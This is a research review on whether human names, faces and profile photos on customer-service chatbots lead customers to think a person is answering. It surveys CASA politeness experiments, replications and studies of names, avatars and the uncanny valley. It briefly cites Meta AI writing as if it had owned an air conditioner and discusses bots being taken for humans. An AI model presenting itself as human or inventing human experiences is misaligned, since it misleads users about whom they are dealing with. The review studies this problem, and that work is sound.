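# Human names, avatars and profile photos on customer-service bots: do they make people think a person is answering?

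## What is an identity cue, and what does it mean for a bot to seem human?

A customer-service bot is a program that answers customers' questions, usually in a chat window on a company's website or app, either instead of a human agent or before one takes over. Older bots look for keywords and send prewritten replies. Newer ones often compose their replies with a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. Bots were already common before LLMs came into use for this. According to the research firm Gartner, 27% of organisations had a chatbot in 2021, and 70% of customers had tried one while sorting out a problem (cited in Rapp, Boldi and colleagues, *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?*, 2023).

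Businesses often give customer-service bots a first name, a drawn or photographed face, or both. They can do this without saying whether the bot is a person. It is hard to find out whether customers then think a person is answering. Researchers have run experiments on how people deal with humanlike machines since the early 1990s, but many of these measured only how people treat a machine or how humanlike they find it, not whether they think it is a person.

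Suppose a phone company customer thinks her bill is too high and clicks on "Chat with us". A window opens with a photograph of a smiling woman in a headset, the name Emma and the title "Customer Care Specialist". Three dots pulse for a couple of seconds, then a message appears: "Oh no, sorry about that! Let me have a look at your bill." The words "virtual assistant" are in smaller type at the very bottom of the window.

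Everything in that window that suggests who is answering is an identity cue. The name is one, and so are the job title, the face and the small print. The photograph is also a visual cue, meaning an identity cue that people see as an image; a logo or a cartoon robot would be one too. The pulsing dots and the chatty apology are conversational cues, features of the messages themselves that suggest a person. The small print is a disclosure, a statement or label telling the user that the agent is a bot or an AI. It is a rather poor disclosure, since "virtual assistant" is also a common job title for human beings who do office work remotely. (Researchers do not all divide things up this way. Go and Sundar, in an experiment of 2019, list visual, identity and conversational cues side by side, so "identity cue" is a narrower phrase in their work.)

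Wording alone can provide many such cues. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sorted them into 19 types in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, using 395 examples from news stories, social media posts and research papers. In one example, Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, wrote as if it had owned an air conditioner, describing an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using". The 19 types are only candidate cues, because the researchers chose cases that somebody had already described as humanlike or harmful and did not test how strongly each type of wording affects readers.

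None of these cues proves whether a person or a bot is answering. Emma may be a bot, or she may be a woman in a call centre, working under her own name or one the company assigned to her. In some chats, an AI system drafts the replies and a person decides what to send, with or without changes. In others, a bot opens the chat and passes it to a human colleague when it gets stuck, perhaps under the same name and picture, so the customer talks first to a bot and then to a person. Customers who think a person is answering are therefore sometimes correct, and anyone who wants to count the mistaken ones has to know who or what was answering at each point in the chat.

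### Politeness towards a computer

Much of the theory behind names and faces on bots comes from a research tradition called computers as social actors, or CASA. According to this tradition, people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. The standard reference is *Computers are social actors* (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994). Its best-known experiment tested whether people extend to computers a courtesy they show each other. When a teacher asks you how the lesson went, you say it was great, but when somebody else asks how the teacher did, you may be franker.

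*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-two people came to the laboratory one at a time and used a black NeXT computer with a black-and-white monitor. The program used text and buttons, with no pictures or voice. It presented twenty facts about Americans, such as that 30% of teenagers kiss on the first date, and after each one participants marked how much they already knew about it. The experimenters told them that the computer would use these answers to decide what to present next, but everyone got the same material in the same order. Participants then took a test, after which the screen showed their right and wrong answers and a message that the computer had done a great job.

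The two groups differed only in where they evaluated the computer. Half the participants did so on the machine they had just used, and the other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room. Those who used the same machine gave more favourable ratings on twenty of the questionnaire's twenty-two adjectives, which included "competent", "fair" and "friendly". Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if they were all being polite.

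Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and again when the tutoring was delivered in recorded human speech. The voice made people no more polite than plain text had. This is a reason to doubt that each added human feature makes people behave more socially, though the experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest difference. Nass, Moon and Carney reported the politeness work in a 1999 journal article, with thirty participants in the text study and thirty in the voice study, each group split across three ways of answering.

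When the experimenters explained their prediction afterwards, every participant said confidently that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would. The experimenters also asked whether they had been thinking of the programmer, and none said they had. Participants who had used two computers all assumed that the same person had programmed both, so a wish to spare the programmer's feelings does not easily explain why they answered more frankly on the second one.

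In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) explained this behaviour using the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness, which is roughly the state of following a familiar script without noticing details that show it doesn't apply. On their account, a few features of a conversation, such as taking turns, are enough to make people follow the script for dealing with other people, without considering that their partner is a machine. Besides politeness, Nass and Moon reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them, and thought that a television set presented as a "specialist" gave them better programmes than a "generalist" set did. Similarly, the label "Customer Care Specialist" in a chat window might raise a customer's opinion of the answers without the customer considering whether a bot can be a specialist.

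The word "anthropomorphism" has caused some confusion. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1992 talk at Stanford, Nass said that people who knew computers well were showing anthropomorphism. Eight years later, Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation, but by then they used the word more strictly, to mean a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities. Later researchers have tended to keep the word but distinguish two kinds. Mindful anthropomorphism is a considered judgement that a machine has humanlike qualities, which the person would stand by if asked. Mindless anthropomorphism is treating the machine as though it had those qualities without thinking about it, and quite possibly denying it afterwards.

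The participants in the politeness experiment knew they were using a computer. Reeves and Nass chose people who used computers every day, many of whom also wrote programs, so that nobody could attribute the result to ignorance. The experiment gave them no opportunity to think a person was answering. The text on the screen avoided the word "I" and referred to "this computer". When Reeves and Nass write that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which can suggest otherwise, they mean a belief that shows only in how people behave. If they had asked the twenty-two participants "is this a person?", there is every reason to think that all of them would have said no.

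So a study in this tradition may explain why a customer types "thanks, Emma!" at the end of a chat, but it isn't evidence that the customer thinks Emma is a real person.

### Does the effect still hold?

Reeves and Nass explained their results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so brains that evolved in that time respond to a machine that behaves socially as they would to a person. If they are right, thirty years of progress in computing should not have changed how people respond. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports the first direct repeat of the politeness experiment, run at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

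She used the published scripts for the twenty facts, the test, the computer's praise of its own performance and the questionnaire. People answered the questionnaire either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The original comparison had about ten people in each group, while hers had 132 people in total, with an average age just under 23. In the original, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both. The replication also did not reproduce the original difference in how much people's answers varied.

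Heyselaar concludes that the effect was short-lived and may apply only to technology that is still new to people. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, and a machine that commented on its own teaching was unusual. She points to a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. Her explanation is plausible, but her experiment did not test it, since it had no condition with an unfamiliar machine. Another possibility is that the original effect, measured on twenty people, came out far too large by chance. A failed replication alone cannot show whether people have changed or the effect was never that big.

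She also raises another difficulty with the result. People now expect computers to share data through the cloud, so participants may have assumed that the first computer would have access to what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The figures support this slightly, since 5.7 is close to the old polite score and well above the old frank one, but raw ratings from two countries and three decades apart are hardly comparable. Politeness is also only one of the social habits that the CASA researchers studied.

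A follow-up preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, helps decide between these readings. It finds no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but finds one in older adults, particularly those between 43 and 51. If that holds up, the original result was probably not a fluke, and a failure to find the effect among students is little guide to a phone company's whole customer base. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity and to people becoming less sensitive to social signals from computers. This explanation is incomplete, since a 45-year-old has had many more years with computers than a 20-year-old. Perhaps the effect depends on what computers were like when a person first got used to them.

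Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the replication. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the result for desktop computers but argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots and LLMs, because they are new and give off richer social signals than desktops did. That claim still needs to be tested by repeating the experiment with a modern bot. *One size fits all?*, a study of robots, supports the critics. Its participants did not show robots the small considerations that people show each other, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

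*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a middle position in its review of the theory. On this view, people who deal with machines often enough stop applying their habits from human conversation and develop separate ones for machines. Typing "cancel order" to a support bot without a greeting is one such habit.

For a customer looking at Emma's photograph, this dispute matters less than it might seem. If the sceptics are right and people are becoming less polite to machines, a business would lose one reason to give its bot a name. But customers could still mistake the bot for a person, and might then be polite because they think a person is answering.

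### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A social response is something a user does, such as thanking, apologising or softening a criticism. Perceived humanness is how humanlike a user rates an agent on a scale. Identity belief is a factual judgement about whether a person or a machine is answering. Researchers also often measure social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone, which is closely related to perceived humanness and measured with similar questionnaires. The sample items below are invented, in the usual style of such studies.

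| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Social response | Recording behaviour, or comparing ratings given "to the agent's face" with ratings given elsewhere | Does the customer write "thank you" before closing the chat? |
| Perceived humanness | Rating scale | "The agent seemed: 1 (machinelike) to 7 (humanlike)" |
| Social presence | Agreement with statements | "I had a sense of human contact during the chat" (1 to 7) |
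| Identity belief | Direct question | "Who do you think was answering you: a person or an automated system?" |

A person can score high on any of the first three measures and still answer "an automated system" to the last. In one output from DeVrio and colleagues' collection, Meta AI wrote "Haha, I'm just an AI" and then joked about a television series. A reader might well rate that as warm and humanlike, even though it includes a plain disclosure. DeVrio and colleagues list a user's belief that a human is talking as a separate harm from misplaced trust and emotional dependence, which can affect people who have no doubt that they are using software.

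Questionnaires that aim to measure mindless anthropomorphism tend to ask how well words like "friendly" or "likeable" describe the agent, while those that aim to measure the mindful kind ask directly how humanlike it was. But people also call cafés friendly, so a high friendliness rating alone doesn't show that they responded to the agent as a person. The politeness experiment avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the same performance that people entered on two different machines. Its evidence was the difference between those ratings, not how high they were. A study that only finds that people rate a bot with a face as "friendlier" than one without provides weaker evidence of mindless anthropomorphism.

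Customers' behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of whether they think a person is answering. Rapp and colleagues read 1,060 real conversations (12,477 exchanges) with a customer-care bot that had only minimal humanlike features. They looked at whether users addressed it as a person or a machine, and they say they were not trying to establish what users had in mind. Humanness in these chats was a matter of degree. It could change within one conversation, and it depended on particular abilities the customer needed at that moment, such as noticing that she was upset. They also point out that a customer may approach the chat as though she were filling in a complaint form. She writes full sentences, explains her grievance and signs off properly, which looks social, but she may not have thought about who, if anyone, is reading.

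### What participants know before they start

Imagine an experiment with two versions of a support bot, one called "Emma" and one called "Support Bot". The researchers tell all participants at the outset that they will be chatting with a chatbot. On average, participants rate Emma's humanness at 4.8 out of 7 and Support Bot's at 4.1. The difference may be real and useful to a designer, but it concerns only perceived humanness. A participant who gives Emma a 6 is rating her as humanlike for a chatbot. The study can't show that a human name makes people think a human is answering, because the researchers fixed everyone's identity belief before the first message.

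*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* varied how humanlike an AI presenter of health information was, told participants explicitly that the presenter was AI, and measured social presence, defined as a sense of co-presence, closeness and warmth. This is the right design for studying what humanlike cues do under full disclosure. A high social presence score means that people felt in contact with something they had just read was artificial.

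Older studies often used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person writes the replies and participants think they come from a machine. Before LLMs, scripted bots broke down whenever a participant wrote something unexpected. A human operator could keep the conversation going while researchers compared the effects of different profile pictures.

The drawback is that the participants were in fact talking to a person. If they rated the "bot" as humanlike, that was partly because of the operator's typing rhythm, slips and common sense. Any who suspected that a human was there were right, so their suspicion doesn't show that the avatar deceived them. These results describe how people reacted to a "bot" that conversed better than the real bots of the day. In that one respect it may be closer to current bots than those in the scripted experiments are, but an LLM also answers faster than anyone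 can type and makes different mistakes.

Researchers can also vary what people are told and keep everything else the same. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants in their first study the same interaction, but told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. This is a good way to learn how a belief affects people, but it can't show what would lead them to form that belief when nobody has told them anything, as when a customer opens a chat window.

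An experiment that did ask people whether their chat partner was human shows how much the instructions matter. In *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust of Perceived Human and Intelligent System Partners* (Elson, Derrick and Merino, 2021), 48 students ranked items by their usefulness for surviving first in a desert and then on a reef, with a chat partner to consult. The partner was a scripted, pre-LLM chatbot with no face and no human operator. Asked at the end whether they thought it was an automated chatbot or a human survival expert, 34 students said chatbot and 14 said human.

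According to the paper's method section, the experimenters told the students that their partner was a human expert, although the introduction describes the partner's identity as unspecified. The 14 students (29%) who took the bare text bot for a human therefore only had to keep believing what they had been told. The other 34 are more striking because they worked out from the conversation that it was false. Eleven students mentioned that they had to phrase questions rigidly, nine that the replies came too fast and seven that the tone was unnatural. Four found it implausible that an expert would be available at all, one of them because it was half past seven on a Sunday evening. An LLM would remove most of the need for rigid phrasing, and a typing delay could hide the speed of the replies. Neither would make it more plausible that a person is available at odd hours, when plenty of customers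 contact support.

The students who thought the partner was human also trusted it more in the second round (4.14 against about 3.6 on the trust scale). Elson and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the belief caused the trust, because the belief wasn't randomly assigned and some trait of the students could explain both. Seeming human is also different from being taken for a person. One student who believed the partner was a human expert advised it to "have more human-like qualities", such as making jokes. That student would presumably have given it a mediocre rating for humanness, as a customer might with a human agent who pastes in stock replies.

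To find out how Emma's name and photograph affect identity belief, a researcher would have to say nothing about who is answering, show the name and face to a random half of the participants, and ask everyone at the end whether they thought they were talking to a person. Asking halfway through would raise a doubt that the customer may not have had. A forced choice between "person" and "machine" makes people guess, so it helps to include another group who really do talk to a person. If 30% of that group also say "person", then 30% in the bot group means very little. The question should also allow the answer "I hadn't thought about it", which may be accurate for someone who only wants her bill corrected.

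## Does a human name make a customer-service bot seem human?

Businesses name their bots in roughly four ways. One is to use an ordinary first name, such as Emma. The coding tool Cursor, for example, had a support bot called Sam. Many companies show only a first name for their human agents too, so a name like this could belong to a person at least as easily as to a program. Adding a surname or a job title suggests a person more strongly. Software seldom has a surname, and "Emma Clarke, Customer Care Specialist" sounds like an employee whom a customer could name in a complaint.

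Other businesses invent a brand name. "Billio" would suggest a product, although a customer might still imagine an employee typing under it, as people do when a company's social media account answers them. Still others use a functional name that describes the agent's job, such as "virtual assistant" or "Support Bot". The word "bot" in "Support Bot" also discloses that the agent is automated.

Some bots have brand names that are also women's names. Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns*, mention Cora, the bot of NatWest and the Royal Bank of Scotland, and Cleo, a budgeting assistant. A customer who has seen the advertisements will take Cora for a product, but one who hasn't may see a woman's name. Researchers have mostly compared ordinary first names with functional or code-like ones, so the effects of surnames and brand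 names remain unclear.

### Emma and ChatBotX

In *Living up to the chatbot hype*, Araujo (2018) asked participants to chat with an online shop's bot for up to three minutes to change the delivery address on an imaginary flower order. The bot was working pre-LLM software with no hidden human operator. 91% of participants got the address changed.

The humanlike version of the bot was named Emma and wrote informally, and participants began and ended the chat with words like "hello" and "goodbye". The machinelike version was named ChatBotX and wrote in formal, computer-like language, and participants used commands like "start" and "quit". Neither version had a profile picture.

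Araujo also varied how the instructions introduced the bot. Half the participants read only that they would deal with a "virtual agent", while the other half read that it was "powered by artificial intelligence (AI)" and used machine learning to hold conversations automatically. Combining the two bots with the two introductions made four groups. Araujo recruited 207 people, most of them American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and the rest students or people reached through Facebook. After exclusions, 175 remained, with an average age of 31.

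To measure mindful anthropomorphism, participants rated on seven-point scales how human or machinelike, natural or unnatural, and lifelike or artificial the bot was. Emma scored 1.17 points higher than ChatBotX, about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). To measure mindless anthropomorphism, participants rated on a ten-point scale how well "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described the bot. Emma scored 1.39 points higher, a little over half a standard deviation. Social presence did not differ significantly between the two bots overall.

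The introduction mattered mainly for ChatBotX. Participants who had read about AI rated it 1.29 points lower on mindless anthropomorphism and 0.95 points lower on social presence than those who had read only "virtual agent". Emma's scores did not change significantly, so among people who had read about AI, Emma did score higher than ChatBotX on social presence. Araujo suggests that when a bot has no human features to hold people's attention, the mention of AI makes them more aware that they are dealing with a machine.

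Araujo also measured participants' attitude to the flower shop and their satisfaction. Both were slightly better with Emma, but neither difference was significant. The paper does report a significant gain in emotional connection, measured by items such as whether the company "actually cares about me". The gain was 0.53 points out of seven, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.62.

The interval for emotional connection looks too narrow. It is less than a quarter as wide as the intervals for attitude and satisfaction, which the same people rated on seven-point scales. Ratings of emotional connection varied more than those ratings did, so its interval should have been at least as wide. There is probably a mistake in the calculation or the reporting, and until somebody checks it, this result is poor evidence that a humanlike bot brings customers closer to a company.

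The difference in humanness ratings has no such problem, but it doesn't show whether the name had any effect. No participant met a bot named Emma that used ChatBotX's wording, or the reverse, so the results would have looked the same if the informal wording had produced the whole difference. Araujo writes that humanlike language or a humanlike name was sufficient to make the bot seem more human, but the experiment supports only a claim about the name, wording and greetings together.

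Several later studies have the same limitation. Ng and colleagues asked 410 people in Britain to imagine a bank's chatbot from a written description. One description was of "XRO23" and the other was of "Emma", who was also empathetic, polite, a good listener and able to adapt to the customer. People expected more social presence from Emma, but they did not trust her more, and they were more willing to share their account number and sort code with XRO23. This study is an even weaker test of names, because Emma had four other humanlike features and nobody chatted with either bot.

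Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, compared a charity bot called Benji with a bot that had no name, avatar or story. Benji had a robot avatar and a short life story in which it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden researcher followed one of two scripts, one emotional and one full of statistics. Benji did not score significantly higher on mindful anthropomorphism. The researchers report a rise in mindless anthropomorphism, but the difference was not significant within either script. With only 76 students in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

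The researchers started with 86 students and dropped ten who failed a check, which included questions about whether the bot had a name and an avatar. This is normal practice, but it can make a name look more effective than it would be on a business's website, where some customers never notice it.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* describes a 2025 experiment with 244 people and a bot that wrote partly with GPT-4. Even with this newer technology, the bot's name and picture still changed together. "Jamie" always appeared with a cartoon silhouette of a person, and "AI-Bot-002" always appeared with a robot picture. The researchers varied emotional wording and emojis separately, but they can't separate the name's effect from the picture's.

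### Changing only the name

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied a chatbot's name, picture and writing style separately. Their simulated financial adviser was named "David" or "bot#156", had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a humanlike or machinelike way. They assigned people at random to the eight possible combinations. Each participant asked for investment advice, with prompts beside the chat to help, and received a recommendation. The analysis covered 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States.

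The name made no measurable difference to how humanlike the adviser seemed. On a seven-point scale, the versions with the name "David" averaged 3.859 and the versions with "bot#156" averaged 3.852, a gap of 0.005 standard deviations. The study had enough participants to make a true difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction unlikely.

The photograph and the humanlike writing each had a small effect, of 0.20 and 0.29 points respectively. Even the adviser with all the humanlike features scored only 0.57 points higher than the one with none, about half the difference Araujo found. An adviser with David's name and photograph but machinelike writing scored no higher than the one with no humanlike features.

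Reani and colleagues' experiment found no difference between the names, which is more striking because the comparison favoured the human name. "bot#156" contains the word "bot" and a serial number, both of which ought to make an agent seem more like a machine. "ChatBotX" and "AI-Bot-002" have the same feature. If Emma scores higher than ChatBotX, the human name may have raised Emma's score or the machine-like name may have lowered ChatBotX's, and only a third version with no name could show which.

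This result may not apply to support bots, because people with savings at stake may pay more attention to an investment adviser's advice than to its name. The average could also hide combinations of cues in which a name helps. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, another online experiment, offers some support for that idea. Nonverbal cues alone made an agent seem less humanlike, but they had a positive effect when combined with human wording or human identity cues. A typing delay, for example, might seem natural from "David" but merely annoying from "bot#156".

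In *Business types matter*, Youn and Cho (2023) also varied the name separately. Their 520 Mechanical Turk participants saw an AI chatbot named either "Mary" or "virtual assistant", with a partly or fully humanlike picture, at either a bank or a café. Youn and Cho measured attitude to the chatbot, intention to use its app and intention to accept its recommendation. They report significant effects of both the name and the picture, but these effects depended on each other and on the type of business. Participants responded better to the more humanlike presentation at the café, which Youn and Cho treat as a business people visit for pleasure, than at the bank, which they treat as practical.

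This doesn't contradict the result for "David", because customers can like a bot without finding it humanlike. A customer might prefer ordering coffee from Mary just because the name is pleasant. The experiment compared Mary with the rather dull "virtual assistant". It didn't test a cheerful brand name, which might have done as well. Youn and Cho describe an advantage at the café, but disputing a phone bill is probably more like dealing with the bank.

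Evidence from bots that people had used in real life looks more favourable to names at first. Söderlund, Oikarinen and Tan (2020), in *The service robots have already arrived*, asked 110 business students to remember an encounter with a company's virtual agent. Of these agents, 48% had a name, 44% had a gender and 24% had a face. Named agents seemed more humanlike than nameless ones (a correlation of 0.25, or a gap of about half a standard deviation). The correlation was also 0.25 for having a gender, and 0.30 for having a face.

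Söderlund and colleagues conclude that these features contribute to perceived humanness, but their study was a survey in which names were not randomly assigned. A company that names its agent may also write better replies for it. Many named agents presumably had a gender and some had a face, but the analysis examined each feature without adjusting for the others. Students could also have been more likely to remember an agent's name if the agent had seemed human, which would produce the same correlation. When Reani and colleagues assigned names at random, the gap of half a standard deviation did not appear.

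The students were also no more satisfied with agents that had names (the correlation was 0.04). The paper nevertheless describes names as increasing satisfaction by making agents seem more human. Named agents did seem more humanlike, and students were more satisfied with humanlike agents. But if names increased satisfaction in this way, something else about the named agents must have cancelled the benefit.

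### Female names

Most first names also suggest a gender, and businesses have tended to choose female names for their bots. In a study published in 2020, Feine and colleagues classified about 77% of 1,375 chatbots as female, either by default or as the only option. That figure isn't strictly a count of female names, because a bot's picture or description can also indicate its gender.

One explanation is that people see women as warmer and think machines lack warmth. In *The most human bot*, Borau, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) tested whether this makes female bots seem more human, in five online studies with over 3,000 participants in total. As they explain in an article for The Conversation, they asked participants directly how human a bot was and which emotions they attributed to it, including some that supposedly distinguish humans from machines. They also used an implicit association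 test, which times how quickly people sort words or pictures to see which ideas they associate. Female bots scored as more human than male ones on all the direct and implicit measures and on most of the emotion measures. In a study about health care, people also preferred a female chatbot to a male one.

If female bots seem more human than male ones, Reani and colleagues might have found a larger difference from "bot#156" with "Emma" than with "David". Repeating their experiment with a woman's name would test this. Borau and colleagues compared female bots with male ones, so their results don't show how either would do against a bot without a gender. They also studied gender in general, which companies convey with voices and bodies as well as names.

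Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) point out that users often attribute human characteristics, including gender, to systems such as ChatGPT even when the design contains no explicit cue. If customers also do this with a bot called "Support Bot", that might be one reason replacing a functional name with a human one changes so little.

### Seeming human and passing for human

This evidence suggests that renaming "Support Bot" to "Emma", with no other change, would make it seem little or no more human to customers. That conclusion rests mostly on one large experiment with one male name, so it could change. The stronger claims for names come from studies in which researchers also changed something else or didn't assign the names at random.

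None of these comparisons of names reports whether a human name makes more people think a person is answering. Araujo told everyone that they would meet a virtual agent. Söderlund and colleagues told their students that a virtual agent is a computer-generated character before asking about it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, did examine whether their 790 participants took a charity's bot for a human, but everyone saw the same first name, either as "Jessie" or as "Jessie [bot]", so the experiment tests the effect of the "[bot]" label.

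A name could plausibly affect this belief more than it affects the ratings. Customers who haven't been told who is answering must work it out from what is on the screen, and a first name is a reasonable clue. It becomes a weaker clue as more bots get first names. Someone who has already dealt with Cora at the bank and Cleo on her phone may no longer take "Emma" as a sign that a person is answering.

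## Does a face do more than a name, and a photograph more than a drawing?

In rough order of realism, the picture next to a support bot's messages can be the company's logo, a robot icon, an animal, a cartoon person, a drawn portrait, a stock photograph, an AI-generated face or a photograph of a real employee.

Each step up to the drawn portrait mostly makes the picture look more human. The pictures in the last three steps may look equally human, especially as thumbnails, and a customer may have no way to tell which kind she is looking at. But an employee's portrait shows someone who works for the company, a stock photograph shows a model who probably has no connection to it, and a generated face doesn't show a real person.

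A human agent's messages can appear beside a logo or a cartoon. But a photograph of a woman in a headset suggests a human agent more strongly than a robot icon does, so it would probably sway customers who have no other clues.

### Do people take a face for a person?

The experiments on names left open whether a name changes what people believe, but faces have been tested more directly. In *Human or AI Customer Service?* (2025), Cao, Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of avatar for customer-service chatbots: human, caricature, animal and functional. (Robot designers use "functional" for a form that reflects the machine's job rather than a living thing.) The more humanlike the avatar, the more likely people were to class the agent as human rather than AI.

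So people treat the picture as evidence about who is answering, which is sensible, since human agents can have portraits too. But Cao and colleagues studied first impressions, when people have little besides the picture to judge by. A customer may change her mind after two or three replies, and the picture could have a much smaller effect on her by then.

The researchers also used eye tracking to record fixations, the short pauses in which the eye takes in detail. People fixated more often and for longer on human and caricature avatars than on animal and functional ones. This shows that people notice a face, but not what they conclude from it. They might linger on a portrait because they like it, or because they are trying to work out whether it is real.

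In another eye-tracking experiment, in 2023, Chen, Guo and colleagues varied a chatbot's appearance and conversational style. People looked more often and for longer at the more humanlike versions. A humanlike appearance and style also jointly raised social presence, trust and satisfaction, but they had no joint effect on gaze. This is a further reason for caution about gaze, since a good measure of trust should have shown the joint effect too.

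Cao and colleagues' finding about caricatures may be their most useful one for businesses. Compared with the other two types of avatar, both human and caricature avatars made the bot seem warmer and more competent, and raised social presence and trust. The researchers recommend caricatures over photographs of real individuals, partly for privacy and partly because a very realistic picture may unsettle people or lead them to expect too much. If more humanlike avatars are more likely to pass for human, a caricature should also mislead fewer customers than a realistic portrait, while still making the bot seem friendly.

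That would only work if a bot can seem warm without seeming human. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, found some indication that it can. This meta-analysis pooled 1,191 effect sizes from earlier studies of how customers see human and automated agents. Impressions of humanlikeness, warmth and competence emerged in parallel, and humanlikeness did not appear to be a precondition for the other two.

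Nobody will mistake an animal avatar for a person, but the animals in Cao and colleagues' study lacked the advantages of the caricatures. Animal designs also did badly in *Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector*, a survey about customer-service robots in Dubai. Only 39% of respondents accepted animal-looking robots, against 53.3% for cartoonish ones and 61.1% for robots that were clearly mechanical but humanlike in form. Androids, which look most like real people, got 50.4%. Physical robots are rather different from pictures in a chat window, and accepting a design is not the same as trusting it, but these results do not support the idea that customers want as much realism as possible.

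### How much difference does a face make?

Reani and colleagues' experiment with an investment adviser allows the fairest comparison between a face and a name, because they varied the two separately. The name had practically no effect on how human the adviser seemed, and the photograph had a small one, about a seventh of a standard deviation, judging by the other figures they report.

The estimated effect of a face was larger than that of a name, but the difference might be due to chance, because each estimate could easily be off by about 0.15 points. The experiment is stronger evidence that both effects are small than that they differ.

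Older research on faces in software found a somewhat larger effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism of human-like faces* (2007) pooled 25 studies that compared interfaces with and without a humanlike figure. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in the results, which corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size.

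Adding a figure had a larger effect than animating it to behave more realistically, which fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from having some kind of face. The effects were also larger in questionnaires and interviews than in behaviour such as task performance and memory. This may be because participants can guess what a smiling face is for and adjust their ratings to match, but can't as easily change how much they remember.

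These studies all predate LLMs and covered many kinds of software besides customer service. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* points out that findings about animated characters, which can nod and smile, apply only partly to a chatbot with a still profile picture. Its review of earlier research found three studies, none involving a chatbot, that tested whether cues such as faces and names, separately from wording and timing, made a technology seem more human. The cues had this effect for a driving agent and for products in a web shop, but not for a health website.

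Two student theses on customer-service bots found no significant effect of a face. In an experiment with 339 participants, Raunio (2021), in *Chatbot anthropomorphism*, gave an online shop's chatbot a human picture, a robot picture or a logo, and either a formal or an informal style. Neither the picture nor the style significantly changed how useful, helpful, competent, trustworthy or easy to use participants found the bot, or their attitude to using chatbots in future.

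Raunio also interviewed 12 people, who said they preferred a human or robot picture to a logo. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, because people asked to compare pictures may well have a favourite even if the picture hardly affects their opinion of a bot that has just helped them return shoes. The interviewees also said they wanted to know when they were dealing with a bot rather than a human agent.

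The other thesis, *More Human, Less Bot* (van Driel, 2024), tested what a face adds to a bot that already has a human name. Each participant saw one of three recorded conversations, identical in wording, in which a customer complained to a chatbot called "Eva" about damaged sunglasses. Eva appeared as a faceless figure, a humanlike stock picture from iStock, or an animated face that smiled at good news and looked sad at bad news. The three versions did not differ significantly in how humanlike, natural, lifelike or professional they seemed.

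Participants who found Eva more humanlike tended to be more satisfied and to trust her more. Van Driel takes this as a sign that social presence matters to customers, but it could also mean that people who like a bot rate it highly on everything. The study can't rule this out because it randomly assigned only the pictures, not how humanlike participants found Eva.

Both theses deserve less weight than a large published experiment. Raunio had about 113 people for each picture, enough to detect a moderate effect most of the time but not one as small as a seventh of a standard deviation. Van Driel had 73 usable responses, about 24 for each version, and his participants only watched someone else's chat. His results are compatible with no effect, the small effect that Reani and colleagues found, or even a moderate one.

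Student theses are still worth having because students must submit them whatever the result. A researcher who finds no effect may never write up the study, or a journal may reject it. If studies with positive results are more likely to be published, the published effects will be too large on average.

Small studies make this problem worse. With two groups of 24 people, a difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a photograph really adds a seventh of a standard deviation to perceived humanness, any study of that size that reports a significant gain must overstate the effect about fourfold, however careful the researchers were. Some of the published effects of faces are probably inflated, though we can't tell from two theses by how much.

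### The uncanny valley

The idea that a face can be too realistic goes back at least to 1970, when the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human. Then their liking drops sharply and they find it eerie. Their liking recovers only when the robot is practically indistinguishable from a healthy person. The drop is called the "uncanny valley" because it looks like a valley on a graph of liking against human likeness.

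Mori drew the curve to illustrate his idea, not to summarise measurements. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real until you shake it and find it is cold. He thought the reaction might be a survival instinct, since corpses also look almost like living people. Another explanation is that people expect an almost human figure to look and behave like a human, and feel uneasy when it doesn't. They don't expect this of an industrial robot or a stuffed animal.

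*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (2021) confirmed that the effect exists across many kinds of research, but *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* describes the findings on robots as inconclusive and pools 49 further studies for that reason. A support bot's profile picture is much less likely to produce the effect than a robot, because the picture is small and still, and Mori thought that movement makes the valley deeper.

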